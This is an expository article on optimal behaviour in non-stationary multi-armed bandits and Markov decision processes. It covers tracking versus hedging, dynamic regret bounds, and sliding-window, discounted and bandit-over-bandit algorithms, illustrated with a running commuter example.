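# Optimal Behavior in Non-Stationary Bandits and Markov Decision Processes

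## Bandits, decision processes and how they change

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward each time. It does not know beforehand which arm gives the highest average reward and can find out only by trying them. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A Markov decision process adds a state of the world, and the agent's choices affect this state as well as the reward. The statistician William Thompson wrote about bandits in 1933, with clinical trials in mind, and both models have since become standard in computer science, operations research and economics.

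Most of the classical theory assumes that the payoffs and the rules of the world stay fixed. When they can change, the agent must also choose whether to do what is best under current conditions and switch when those change, or give up some reward now to stay informed and keep its options open. The better choice may depend on the kind of change, and "non-stationary" covers many kinds.

### The two models

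*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a commuter who wants to learn the quickest way to work. Suppose she has three routes: the highway, the river road and the back streets. A morning is a success (reward 1) if she arrives on time and a failure (reward 0) otherwise. Each route has its own probability of success, which she does not know. Each morning's result gives her information only about the route she took.

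In the basic bandit problem of Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a learner picks one of K arms at each of T steps and receives a reward drawn independently from that arm's fixed distribution. The horizon T is the number of steps over which reward counts. A policy is a rule that assigns to every possible history of choices and rewards the next arm to pick, or a probability for each arm.

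In a Markov decision process, she chooses at every junction instead of once at her front door. Her position is the state s and a turn is the action a. The rule p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that she reaches junction s′ with reward r after taking turn a at junction s. The process is Markov because this probability does not depend on how she got to s. A policy can therefore take the form π(a | s), a probability for each action in each state. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual aim as maximizing the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35 percent as much.

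A bandit is a decision process with a single state, so in the basic bandit the commuter can take any of the three routes tomorrow, whatever she picks today. In a process with many states, a turn can lead her to a place from which getting back takes a long time or is impossible.

### Two ways of exploring

Suppose the commuter has driven the highway 1,000 times and arrived on time 600 times. She has driven the river road 1,000 times with 400 successes, and the back streets five times with two. These numbers come from a worked example by Russo and colleagues. If she follows a greedy rule, which always takes the arm with the best average so far, she drives the highway every morning and never finds out whether the back streets are better. Five trips are weak evidence, and the true success rate of the back streets could well be 0.7. Exploring at random wastes trips, because she would take the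 river road as often as the back streets, although 1,000 trips have almost ruled out the river road as the best route.

One better method uses upper confidence bounds. For each arm a, the algorithm UCB1 computes

UCB(a) = (average reward of a so far) + √(2 ln T / n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of times the agent has chosen that arm, and it picks the arm with the highest total. The square root is a margin of error. Slivkins derives it from a standard inequality, by which the true mean lies within this distance of the average except with probability at most 2/T⁴. The rule therefore treats every arm as being as good as the data plausibly allow. With a horizon of 3,000 mornings the margin is about 0.13 for the two familiar routes and about 1.79 for the back streets, so the commuter takes the back streets. If their average stays at 0.4, she goes on taking them until she has about 150 trips on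 record, when their total finally drops below that of the highway.

Thompson sampling uses beliefs instead of margins. For arms that either succeed or fail, the agent can start by considering every success rate equally likely. On each step it draws one success rate at random from its current belief about each arm, picks the arm with the highest draw, observes the reward and updates its belief about that arm by Bayes' rule. It therefore picks each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is the best one, given the data. For the commuter these probabilities are roughly 0.82 for the highway, 0.18 for the back streets and zero for the river road.

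Both methods explore less as evidence accumulates, because the margins shrink and the beliefs narrow. This is reasonable if the success rates never change, but if they do, a thousand trips made over the past several years are weaker evidence of the current rates.

### Kinds of change

Rewards or transition rules can drift, moving a little at every step, or switch abruptly, staying constant between sudden change points. A growing town lengthens the highway trip by a few seconds a month, while a closed bridge lengthens it overnight. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual formal definitions. A drifting quantity f obeys |f(t) − f(t′)| < C|t − t′| for some constant C, and a switching quantity is constant within each of a series of time intervals. A looser assumption caps only the total change over the whole horizon, however it is spread over time. This cap is called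 the variation budget. Learning needs some limit of this sort, because past rewards are no guide to the next step if anything can happen there.

Agents also differ in what they know about the change. The commuter may know the dates of the school holidays, or only that the council digs up a road about twice a year, or nothing. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) calls algorithms prior-based if they need such knowledge and prior-free if they do not. Agents also differ in whether they can see a change when it comes. A road sign may announce a closure, or the only evidence may be a run of late arrivals. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey systems that adapt from their recent history without retraining. They distinguish what changes, how the change unfolds and how observable it is. They also stress that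 old conditions can return, which makes data that had become misleading useful again.

The cause of the change matters at least as much as its speed. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call change passive if it comes from outside, active if the agent's own past actions cause it, and hybrid if both happen together. In their example, a robot does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers all later rewards for both gaits. Running is better on any given day, so a method that treats the wear as passive change will run every day and make the damage worse. If each run lowered all later rewards by 1 percent, running for a hundred days would yield a total reward of about 634, compared with 800 for walking.

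*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies a version in which the choice of policy alters the rewards and transition rules. For example, a navigation app that recommends the back streets to everyone soon makes those streets slow. Most of the theory excludes such cases. According to *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024), work on non-stationary reinforcement learning typically assumes a bounded amount of change that does not depend on the policy.

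For bandits, the same distinction is between rested and restless arms. A rested arm changes only when the agent chooses it, like a dirt track that gets more rutted each time the commuter drives on it. A restless arm changes whether or not the agent chooses it, as traffic does. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) mentions boredom in recommender systems, which fits neither category because an item loses appeal through repetition and regains it after a rest. The difference affects the value of information, because a neglected rested arm stays exactly as the agent left it, while the agent's knowledge of a neglected restless arm grows steadily more out of date.

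### What counts as non-stationary

A bandit is usually defined as non-stationary if its reward distributions change over time. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows that this definition can classify the same bandit as both stationary and non-stationary. In the paper's example, one arm succeeds with probability 0.8, and the other has a success probability of either 0 or 1, redrawn independently at every step with equal chance.

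Suppose the back streets cross a railway line, and each morning a train blocks the crossing with probability 0.5, regardless of the day before. We could equally well describe the probability of arriving on time as jumping between 0 and 1 or as constant at 0.5. The commuter's experience is the same under both descriptions, so driving the route more often could not show which is right.

In a version with memory, the crossing stays as it was the day before with probability 1 − q, and with probability q a fresh toss decides its state. At q = 1 this is the case just described, and at q = 0 the crossing stays open or blocked forever. For values in between, what the commuter learned on Monday goes out of date, even though the law of the process is fixed, with the same q and the same coin every day. Probability theorists would call this process stationary because, as Wibowo and colleagues recall,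 their definition requires only that joint probabilities stay the same when all dates shift by an equal amount. Bandit researchers, however, treat random resets like these as a standard case of abrupt change.

Liu and colleagues propose a test that depends only on what the agent can observe. A bandit is stationary if, for any sequence of arms, the joint distribution of the rewards is the same whichever distinct steps the agent picks them on. The crossing without memory is stationary by this test. With q = 0.1 it is not, because trips on two consecutive mornings end the same way with probability 0.95, and trips a year apart with a probability barely above one half. The same three researchers, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, had used a stricter condition in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022), which required the joint distribution of all arms' rewards to stay the same however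 the steps are reordered. That condition also covers rewards nobody observes. If the outcomes on two routes were correlated on even days but not on odd ones, the bandit would count as non-stationary. The 2023 definition ignores such differences, since a driver who takes one route a day could never notice them.

The newer definition seems better for a theory of behavior, since a difference that no policy can detect cannot matter for any policy. The dispute also matters in practice because dynamic regret, the common measure that compares an agent with the best arm at each moment, depends on which description of the rewards one adopts.

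Non-stationarity can also be defined relative to the agent. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) sets out to formalize the idea that the world appears non-stationary to an agent of limited capacity. For example, if other drivers are also learning and changing routes, the commuter's success rates shift, even though the drivers as a whole might follow one unchanging rule that is too large for her to model.

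### Time as part of the state

A decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on the step t can be made formally stationary by replacing each state s with the pair (s, t). The rules for pairs never change, because t is now one of their inputs. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that their own definition of a changing process can be read this way. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent that does not observe t faces a fixed process whose state is partly hidden.

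Adding t to the state helps only if the agent can return to the same t. This is possible if the process restarts from the beginning many times, since the agent can then try one action at step 40 in one run and a different action at step 40 in the next. Similarly, if traffic depends on the hour of the day, adding the hour to the state gives the commuter an ordinary learning problem, because each hour recurs every day. Adding the date does not help, because whatever she learns in a state such as "highway junction, 4 March 2026" applies to a state she will never see again. As Lecarpentier and Rachelson put it, "no exploration is allowed along the temporal axis".

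Chandak and colleagues make the same point about health care, where nobody can return to past years and try other treatments. An agent that experiences each moment only once therefore needs an assumption about how one moment relates to the next. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume a limit on how fast the environment changes, while Chandak and colleagues assume that the way it changes is fixed.

### Tracking and hedging

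In a fixed decision process with discounting and no final step, some policy that never changes is optimal. When the process itself changes, the agent generally has to change its policy to stay optimal. The open question is whether the prospect of future change should also affect what the agent does today.

Tracking means choosing what would be best if the current conditions, known or estimated, lasted. A commuter who tracks takes whichever route has the best recent record. In a decision process, tracking means planning on a snapshot, which is the process with today's rules held fixed. Some authors use the word more loosely. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), for example, uses it to mean continually updating an approximate solution, whether or not the agent looks ahead to further change.

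Hedging means accepting less expected reward now in order to do better if conditions change. The robot that walks to spare its motors is a borderline case. If the effect of running on the motors is known, the robot is just choosing the larger of two predictable total rewards. Strictly speaking, hedging requires uncertainty about whether the change will happen, and it takes at least three forms.

An agent can keep gathering information as its environment changes. The commuter occasionally tries the river road, although it has been slow for months, because the roadworks may have ended. In a fixed bandit she could stop testing a route once she had tested it enough, but when routes can change, some need for testing always remains. The value of a test then depends on how long its result stays true.

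Option preservation means keeping access to arms or states that could otherwise be lost. Suppose she holds a parking permit at the railway station that lapses if she does not use it, and the waiting list for a new one is long. She loses time by taking the train once a month and learns nothing, because she already knows the timetable, but she keeps the train available in case the highway gets worse.

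An agent can also plan for the worst case. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume a limit on how fast rewards and transition rules can change, and their planner looks for the action that does best under the worst change within that limit. A student driving to an exam might reason this way and take a road that is slower on average but where delays cannot grow much.

An algorithm can both track and hedge, for instance by estimating success rates from recent trips only and adding a margin for uncertainty. An agent may also need one form of hedging but not another. If every arm stays available, the agent has no options to preserve but may still have much to learn. An agent that knows today's rules completely has no reason to test them, but may still have good reason to avoid a one-way street. Preparing for the worst can even work against gathering information, since a pessimist avoids unfamiliar roads.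 Whether optimal behavior involves hedging may therefore depend on the form of hedging.

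## Dynamic regret and the least that change must cost

In the standard theory of bandits with changing rewards, rewards change regardless of what the agent does, and every arm stays available to the end. These assumptions isolate one form of hedging. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with some benchmark, and in this setting it measures the loss that change makes unavoidable even for a very good policy.

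### Two benchmarks

Write μₜ(k) for the mean reward of arm k at step t, and aₜ for the arm that the policy picks at that step. With sums running over t = 1, …, T and E for the expected value, the two usual measures are

static regret = maxₖ Σ μₜ(k) − E[Σ μₜ(aₜ)]

dynamic regret = Σ maxₖ μₜ(k) − E[Σ μₜ(aₜ)].

Static and dynamic regret differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum in their benchmarks. The static benchmark is the total reward of the single best arm, while the dynamic benchmark adds up the reward of the best arm at each step. Dynamic regret is therefore at least as large as static regret, and a policy that switches arms well can have negative static regret.

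The gap between static and dynamic regret can be very large. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one arm that always pays 0 and another whose mean reward follows a cosine wave. The wave averages zero over a full cycle, so a policy that stays on either arm has no static regret. The dynamic benchmark includes only the positive half of the wave, so the same policy has dynamic regret of about 0.32 per step, or 318,000 over a million steps.

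Requiring low static regret on every shorter interval as well is not enough to close this gap in online convex optimization, a related problem. In *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) construct cases in which an algorithm has the best possible regret on intervals but not the best possible dynamic regret.

### Why the all-knowing benchmark never hedges

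Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards*, assume that the mean rewards do not depend on the agent's past choices. Total expected reward is then a sum of T terms, and the choice at step t affects only term t. Someone who knew all the means in advance would maximize each term separately, which is why Jia and colleagues call the problem with known means trivial. For example, a commuter who knows that the highway will close next month should still take it today if it is today's best route.

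The robot that wears out its motors by running is different, because its choice today lowers later terms of the sum. In the bandit problem, nothing carries over from one step to the next except what the agent has learned, so a good policy would accept less expected reward now only to gain information.

A learner can have high dynamic regret without making a mistake, because the dynamic benchmark may be one that no learner could approach. In the earlier bandit with one arm at 0.8 and another redrawn as 0 or 1 at every step, the benchmark of choosing the better arm after each redraw earns 0.9 per step on average. A learner can average at most 0.8, so even the best one has a dynamic regret of 0.1 per step forever. If the second arm is instead described as having a constant mean of 0.5, the same learner has no dynamic regret.

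### The price of a given amount of change

Besbes and colleagues measure change by adding up, over all steps, the largest move in any arm's mean:

variation = Σ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁(k) − μₜ(k)|.

A bridge closure that lowers one route's success rate from 0.8 to 0.3 overnight uses 0.5 units of the variation budget V, the same amount as a steady decline from 0.8 to 0.3 over ten years. The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve over all sequences of means within the budget.

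The method divides the horizon into batches of L steps and restarts learning in each one. Within a batch it runs Exp3, an algorithm that picks arms at random and increases an arm's weight when that arm yields a reward. The loss has two parts.

The first source of regret is learning within each batch. Over L steps, Exp3 falls behind the batch's best single arm by about √(KL), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor in K. Over all T/L batches, this adds up to about T√(K/L), which decreases as the batches get longer.

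The second part of the regret comes from comparing each batch with a single arm while the means keep changing. Let Vⱼ be the variation within batch j. The batch's best single arm is never more than 2Vⱼ behind the current leader. If the gap were larger, that leader would be ahead for the entire batch, because neither arm's mean can move by more than Vⱼ, and the other arm could not be the best single arm. This part adds at most 2VⱼL to the regret per batch, or on the order of VL in total, so the bound grows with the batch length L.

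The two parts balance when T√(K/L) = VL, which gives

L = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) and regret of order K^(1/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For a million steps, ten arms and V = 10, the batches are about 4,600 steps long and the regret is about 46,000. With V = 100, the batches shrink to 1,000 steps and the regret rises to 100,000. If the arms' mean rewards never change, the comparable figure, √(KT), is about 3,200. These figures all leave out constants. With the constants from the proof, the guarantee is about 630,000 for V = 10 and more than a million for V = 100, a bound that any policy meets. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing how regret grows than for estimating its size in a particular case.

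No policy can improve on this growth rate. To show this, Besbes and colleagues again divide time into batches. In each batch, one arm, drawn at random, succeeds with probability ½ + ε and all the others with probability ½. The next batch starts with a new draw, which makes everything learned so far useless. Telling the good arm from the rest takes on the order of K/ε² steps, so if ε is about √(K/L), the batch ends before any policy can reliably find the good arm. The policy loses about εL = √(KL) per batch. Each new draw uses ε of the budget, and the shortest batches the budget allows have the same length L as before. For V = 10, this gives about 215 batches, in each of which the good arm's success probability is less than 0.05 above the others'. In the commuter's hardest case, therefore, one route in ten is slightly better than the others, and which route that is changes every few thousand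 mornings.

Dividing the regret by T gives an average loss per step of about (KV/T)^(1/3), which depends only on the number of arms, K, and the speed of change, V/T. Halving the loss requires change to be eight times slower. If the environment keeps changing at the same speed, V grows in proportion to T and the average loss does not shrink. Regret can grow more slowly than T only if changes become rarer or smaller as the horizon grows.

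### A few large changes

Suppose the mean rewards stay constant except at a few change points, which divide the horizon into S stretches. An agent that knew the change points could restart at each one and, if the stretches were equally long, incur regret of about √(KT/S) in each, or √(SKT) in total. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, achieve the same growth in S and T, up to logarithmic factors, with algorithms that discount or discard old data and require only a rough estimate of the number of changes.

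With ten arms, a million steps and ten changes, the rate is about 10,500. But ten changes of size 1 use up a variation budget of 10, for which the earlier formula gave 46,000. The two results are consistent because the same budget also allows many smaller changes. The hardest case has 215 batches, and using 215 for S in √(SKT) also gives 46,000. For a given total amount of change, the worst arrangement is to split it into pieces just small enough to go undetected.

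### Why neglected arms need testing

An agent that keeps choosing the best arm will notice if that arm gets worse, because its own rewards fall, but it won't notice if an arm it neglects improves. The commuter of the last section took the back streets about 150 times and then returned to the highway. If the council later widens the back streets, she can't learn of it from her highway trips.

Garivier and Moulines turned this into a lower bound. Suppose that in a fixed world, a policy tests an inferior arm N times on average over a horizon of T steps. Now suppose the horizon is divided into equal blocks, and the inferior arm becomes the best in one of them, but the policy cannot know which. Until the policy tests that arm in that block, its observations and choices are the same as in the fixed world. If detecting the improvement takes m tests and the block is shorter than about mT/N steps,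 the block will probably end before the policy has made enough tests. The policy then misses the gain for most of the block, and its loss is proportional to T/N.

In the fixed world, on the other hand, every test of the inferior arm costs reward, so N is at most proportional to the regret there. Combining the two gives

(regret in the fixed world) × (regret with the break) ≥ C · T,

where C depends on the reward distributions. The theorem requires N to lie within a certain range, wide enough to include the cases of interest. UCB1 and similar algorithms are attractive because their regret in a fixed world grows only like log T. By this inequality they must lose on the order of T/log T in some world with a break. For a million steps, without constants, that is a regret of 14 in the fixed world against 72,000 with the break. A policy that accepts a regret of 1,000 in the fixed world could, as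 far as the inequality goes, hold its loss to 1,000 in both. No policy can keep both below the order of √T.

Testing arms that look inferior is a hedge against change. The tests seem wasteful while nothing changes, but a policy that makes only as many as a stationary problem requires can do badly when the rewards change. Old data can also slow a policy's response. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines with three arms and 10,000 steps, one arm's success rate rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at step 3,000 and fell back at step 5,000. UCB1 responded quickly to the rise because it had little data on that arm, which left a wide margin of error. It took very long to respond to the fall because the earlier good results kept the arm's average high.

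Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the regret due to noise from the regret due to checking for changes. If rewards have no noise, one test reveals an arm's current mean exactly. An agent can then test all K arms once every H steps and play the best one in between. The tests add regret of up to KT/H, and the drift between them adds about VH. With the best H, the total is of order √(KVT) when the budget V is at least 1. In the example with V = 10, that means a round of tests every 1,000 steps and a regret of about 10,000. This is much less than the 46,000 with noise, but still three times the √(KT) for a noisy problem in which the mean rewards never change.

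Zhang also works out how much watching is worth paying for. In this version rewards are noiseless, g is the known gap between better and worse arms, and at most one hidden improvement occurs. If a policy may lose no more than r in the case without change, then with n = K − 1 its worst loss under a change is of order

min{gT, g√(nT) + g²nT/(r + gn)}.

For ten arms, a million steps and g = 0.5, leaving out constants, this gives:

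| Loss allowed if nothing changes (r) | Worst loss if an arm improves unseen |
|---|---|
| 10 | 157,000 |
| 100 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 1,700 |

The first thousand spent on tests buys a great deal of protection and the next nine thousand very little.

An agent that knows the total variation will not exceed V can permanently drop any arm that starts more than 2V below the leader, because that arm can never catch up. With V = 0.1 and noiseless rewards, for example, it can drop an arm that starts at 0.5 when another starts at 0.8. An agent without a trustworthy value of V cannot do this. Zhang proves that, with noiseless rewards, any single policy must do worse than the best policy for some budget by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4), or about 18 in the running example. The general problem of scheduling tests when noise is low and the budgets are unknown was still open in October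 2026.

### When change has structure

The T^(2/3) rate allows for any sequence of means within the budget, however abruptly they change. Jia and colleagues asked whether milder change lowers regret. If each mean is a smooth curve over the horizon, with no sudden changes of slope, the rate for a fixed number of arms falls to T^(3/5), up to logarithms. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/5) is about 4,000. Ruling out jumps alone does not improve the rate, since they obtain the same T^(2/3) lower bound with means that change continuously.

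The policy that achieves this does not extrapolate the trend. In the simplest case, one arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other arm's reward changes. The policy starts each period with the changing arm and switches to the constant arm if its losses in that period reach a fixed limit. It does badly when the changing arm starts below zero, loses enough to trigger the switch, and then climbs above zero while the policy is no longer using it. To climb that far within one period, the arm's reward curve must be steep, and a smooth curve needs time to become steep. During that time the curve does not cross zero and the policy does well, so the bad case cannot recur often.

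Jia and colleagues proved a lower bound on dynamic regret of T^((β+1)/(2β+1)) for rewards with smoothness β, where β = 1 excludes only jumps and β = 2 also excludes kinks. They had a matching policy only up to β = 2 and conjectured that the bound was achievable for larger β. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024) proved that an algorithm can achieve the bound for every β, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing β. As β grows, the rate approaches √T, the rate for stationary bandits. Suk also makes a weaker assumption about the rewards, requiring only the gaps between arms to change smoothly, so the result still holds when rain slows all routes equally.

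These rates measure smoothness on a time scale that runs from 0 to 1 over the whole horizon, so a longer horizon means slower change per step. If a seasonal pattern repeats every year, each added year adds bends to the curve, and Suk's formula becomes linear in T for every β.

In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi studied a seller who sets a price in each period and sees only how much customers buy at that price. Demand falls with the price along a line whose height and slope can change, and a budget B limits the sum of squared changes. If demand may change gradually, the lost revenue grows like B^(1/3)T^(2/3). If it changes only in bursts of at least a known minimum size, a policy that tests for changes loses on the order of √T log T, which is less over long horizons. A single burst can make all past sales data worthless, but the seller can detect it with a few tests, while gradual change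 can stay too small to detect and still add up. Ignoring constants, and with B = 1, √T log T becomes the smaller loss only beyond about 24 million periods.

"Smooth" has different meanings in these two lines of work. Keskin and Zeevi use it for any gradual change, including their hard case, a series of small jagged steps. Jia and colleagues use it for curves without kinks, which are the easy case in their work.

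In both of Keskin and Zeevi's settings, the seller keeps charging test prices until the end. They conclude that a seller in a changing market should collect more data in total than one in a fixed market, but should base each estimate on less of it. They give separate policies for gradual change and for bursts, so the seller has to know which kind to expect. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (Jiang and Zhao, 2026) removes this requirement with one algorithm that achieves the better of the two rates, up to logarithmic factors, whichever kind of change occurs. The algorithm also doesn't require the bursts to have a minimum size.

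### What a worst case leaves out

A minimax policy is designed for the hardest sequence of means, which affects how much it explores. With ten arms, a million steps and V = 10, the settings that Besbes and colleagues recommend make their policy pick an arm uniformly at random on nearly 5 percent of steps, or about 47,000 times. With fixed means, the same formula gives about 3,700. If the means change less than the budget allows, most of the extra exploration is wasted, and Besbes and colleagues acknowledge that the policy then explores too much.

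In their simulations, two arms took turns being the better one, following smooth waves, and regret grew roughly as T^0.68. This exponent is close to the theoretical ⅔ because the policy tested arms at the rate suited to the worst case, so it doesn't show that these waves are as hard as the worst case. The later result of Jia and colleagues implies that another policy could achieve regret of about T^0.6 on the same waves.

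Underestimating the variation budget weakens the regret guarantee more than overestimating it by the same factor. Besbes and colleagues extend their guarantee to the case where the true variation differs from the assumed V. If the agent assumes 100 and the true value is 10, the guarantee is 100,000, compared with 46,000 if it had assumed the correct value, again without constants. If it assumes 10 and the true value is 100, the guarantee is about 464,000 instead of 100,000. An agent that cares about guarantees should therefore err on the side of expecting too much change, though this may not be the best choice on average.

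Whether hedging reduces loss on average depends on how likely change is, and minimax bounds do not include that probability. In the table above, raising the allowed loss from 100 to 1,000 adds up to 900 to the loss if nothing changes and cuts the worst-case loss by about 19,000 if an arm improves. Taking these figures at face value, the extra tests reduce expected loss if the chance of such an improvement is above roughly 4.5 percent. A commuter whose town widens a road once in a generation may do better to stay on the highway.

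## Sliding windows, discounting and shared weights

The policy behind Besbes and colleagues' upper bound throws away all its data at the end of each batch. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, point out that regret builds up quickly just after each restart. An agent can forget more smoothly by using only a sliding window of recent steps or by giving old data less and less weight. It can also keep a minimum weight on every option. All three methods let an option that has done badly recover quickly once it improves.

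### Estimates from recent data

Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, applies the UCB rule to the last w steps only. Let N(a) be the number of times the agent picked arm a in those steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm computes

total(a) = (average reward of a in the last w steps) + √(ξ ln w / N(a))

and picks the arm with the highest total. The constant ξ sets how much the agent explores, and during the first w steps the current step t replaces w in the logarithm. An arm with no observations left in the window has an unlimited margin, so the agent tries it at once.

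Discounted UCB, an earlier proposal by Kocsis and Szepesvári, keeps all the data but multiplies the weight of every observation by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at each step. (This factor applies to past data, unlike the discount factor of a Markov decision process, which applies to future rewards.) An observation made s steps ago therefore has weight γˢ. The count N(a) is now the sum of the weights of arm a's observations, and the rule is to pick the arm with the highest value of

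total(a) = (weighted average reward of a) + 2√(ξ ln n / N(a)),

where n is the sum of the counts of all arms. This sum settles at 1/(1 − γ), which is 1,000 for γ = 0.999. At that setting an observation loses half its weight in 693 steps. The discounted version needs little storage, because two numbers per arm are enough, while the window version has to store the last w choices and rewards.

### How a neglected arm comes back

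Suppose the commuter uses discounted UCB with γ = 0.999 and ξ = ½, the value of ξ in Garivier and Moulines's simulations. The highway has a weighted average of 0.6 and a count of 800, and the river road has an average of 0.4 and a count of 200. Their totals are 0.73 and 0.66, so she takes the highway. While she keeps taking it, the river road's average stays at 0.4, because all its observations lose weight at the same rate. But its count falls by 0.1 percent every morning, so its margin widens. After about 430 mornings, its count is 130 and the two totals are equal, so she tries the river road again.

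If the river road is still bad, the new trip narrows its margin and she goes back to the highway for about a week. If the river road's success rate has risen to 0.9, each trip raises its total on average, and she keeps using it. She can do this without considering whether the council might have finished the roadworks.

The drawback is that she never stops testing the worse road. If the two success rates stay at 0.6 and 0.4, she takes the river road on about 13 percent of mornings. Sliding-window UCB with a window of 1,000 and the same ξ has a margin half as wide, and with it she would take the river road on about 5 percent of mornings. Over a million mornings, that is about 51,000 trips and some 10,000 extra late arrivals. With UCB1, using the same ξ and a full memory, she would take the river road only about 170 times.

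Thompson sampling can also use a window or discounting. A windowed version computes its beliefs from the last w steps, and a discounted version multiplies each arm's counts of successes and failures by γ at every step. Suppose the river road has 400 successes and 600 failures. With γ = 0.999, after 5,000 mornings without a trip on that road, these counts shrink to about 2.7 and 4. A success rate drawn from the resulting belief exceeds 0.6 about 15 percent of the time, while one drawn from the original belief would almost never do so. Discounted Thompson sampling has performed well in experiments, but Wei and Srivastava knew of no regret bound for it. Like the UCB versions, it doesn't account for how soon new information will become outdated, which can waste many trips.

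Forgetting alone would not bring the commuter back to the river road. With a discounted average and no margin for uncertainty, she would be doing pure tracking, following the recent record with a delay, and could stay on the highway forever. The margin makes her take a route she estimates to be worse in order to gain information, which is hedging in the sense used here. This hedging is crude because the rule does not account for the value of that information. On her last morning before moving to another town, discounted UCB may still select the river road, although she can no longer use anything she learns there.

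### How long to remember

A short memory gives noisy estimates and a long one gives stale estimates. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, bound the regret of sliding-window UCB with K arms, up to logarithmic factors, by

wV + T√(K/w).

The two terms pull in opposite directions, like the two parts of the regret in the restart policy. The first is the cost of stale data, since a change distorts an arm's estimate until the old observations have left the window. The second is the cost of noise, since a short window holds few observations of each arm. For a million steps, ten arms and V = 10, without constants, the two costs are:

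| Window (steps) | Loss from stale data | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 4,600 | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 22,000 |

Wei and Srivastava choose the window that balances the two sources of regret. It is as long as a batch in the restart policy, about 4,600 steps for V = 10 and 1,000 for V = 100. Their discount factor for a window of w steps is 1 − 1/w, or 0.999 when w = 1,000.

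With these settings, discounted UCB reaches the minimax rate except for an extra factor of ln T. Wei and Srivastava attribute this factor to old data, which discounting never entirely removes. Their own window algorithm does not have it. That algorithm replaces ln w in the margin with ln(w/(K·N(a))), or with zero if this is negative, so an arm that already has its equal share of the pulls in the window gets no margin.

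For abrupt changes, Garivier and Moulines base the window length w on the number of change points instead. The agent has to relearn which arms are inferior in each of the T/w windows, and after each change it may rely on stale data for up to w steps. They set w = 2√(T ln T / number of changes), which is about 2,350 steps for ten changes in a million steps. If changes occur at a constant rate of r per step, the window no longer depends on the horizon and becomes 2√(ln(1/r)/r). For example, a commuter who knows only that roadworks begin about twice a year should, by this formula, use data from the last 62 mornings.

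Their regret bound of order √T, for a fixed number of changes, assumes that the gap between better and worse arms stays the same as the horizon grows. Its constant is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the bound is weak when arms are nearly equal. Mendelson (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, proves that the algorithm itself has this weakness. Even with at most one change point, standard sliding-window UCB has a worst-case regret of at least order (K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3) for any window length, although regret of order √(KT ln(KT)) is possible. For ten arms and a million steps, these rates are about 52,000 and 13,000, ignoring constants. With a short window, the agent keeps forgetting small differences between arms and incurs regret finding them again. With a long window, the former leader can keep the highest total long after the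 change.

### Letting a second bandit choose the window

An agent that does not know V could set the window as if V were 1, which makes it about 21,500 steps long in the running example. The regret bound then grows in proportion to V rather than to its cube root. The bound is about 215,000 for V = 10 and more than two million for V = 100, and the latter guarantees nothing in a run of a million steps.

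Cheung and colleagues use a second bandit algorithm, Exp3, to learn the window length, a method they call bandit-over-bandit. They divide the horizon into blocks of √(KT) steps, which makes 317 blocks of up to 3,162 steps in the example. Exp3's arms are ten candidate windows between 1 and 3,162 steps long, each roughly 2.4 times the length of the one before. At the start of each block, Exp3 draws a window at random, mostly in proportion to the windows' weights, and sliding-window UCB uses it for the whole block. Exp3 then rescales the block's total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and divides it by the probability with which it drew the window. A larger result raises that window's weight more. Dividing by the probability corrects for some windows being tried less often than others.

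Sliding-window UCB has to discard its data at the start of every block because Exp3's guarantee requires that the reward from choosing a given window in a given block not depend on which windows the agent chose before. If data carried over, a window of 500 steps would do better or worse depending on which arms the agent had tried under earlier windows.

Learning the window length adds a term of order K^(1/4)T^(3/4) to the regret bound, or about 56,000 in the example. For V = 100 the total is about 156,000, compared with 100,000 for an agent that knows V, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For V = 10 it is about 103,000, compared with 46,000, so not knowing V increases the bound by a larger proportion when the environment changes less. When V is below about 18, the ideal window is longer than a block, so the algorithm cannot use it.

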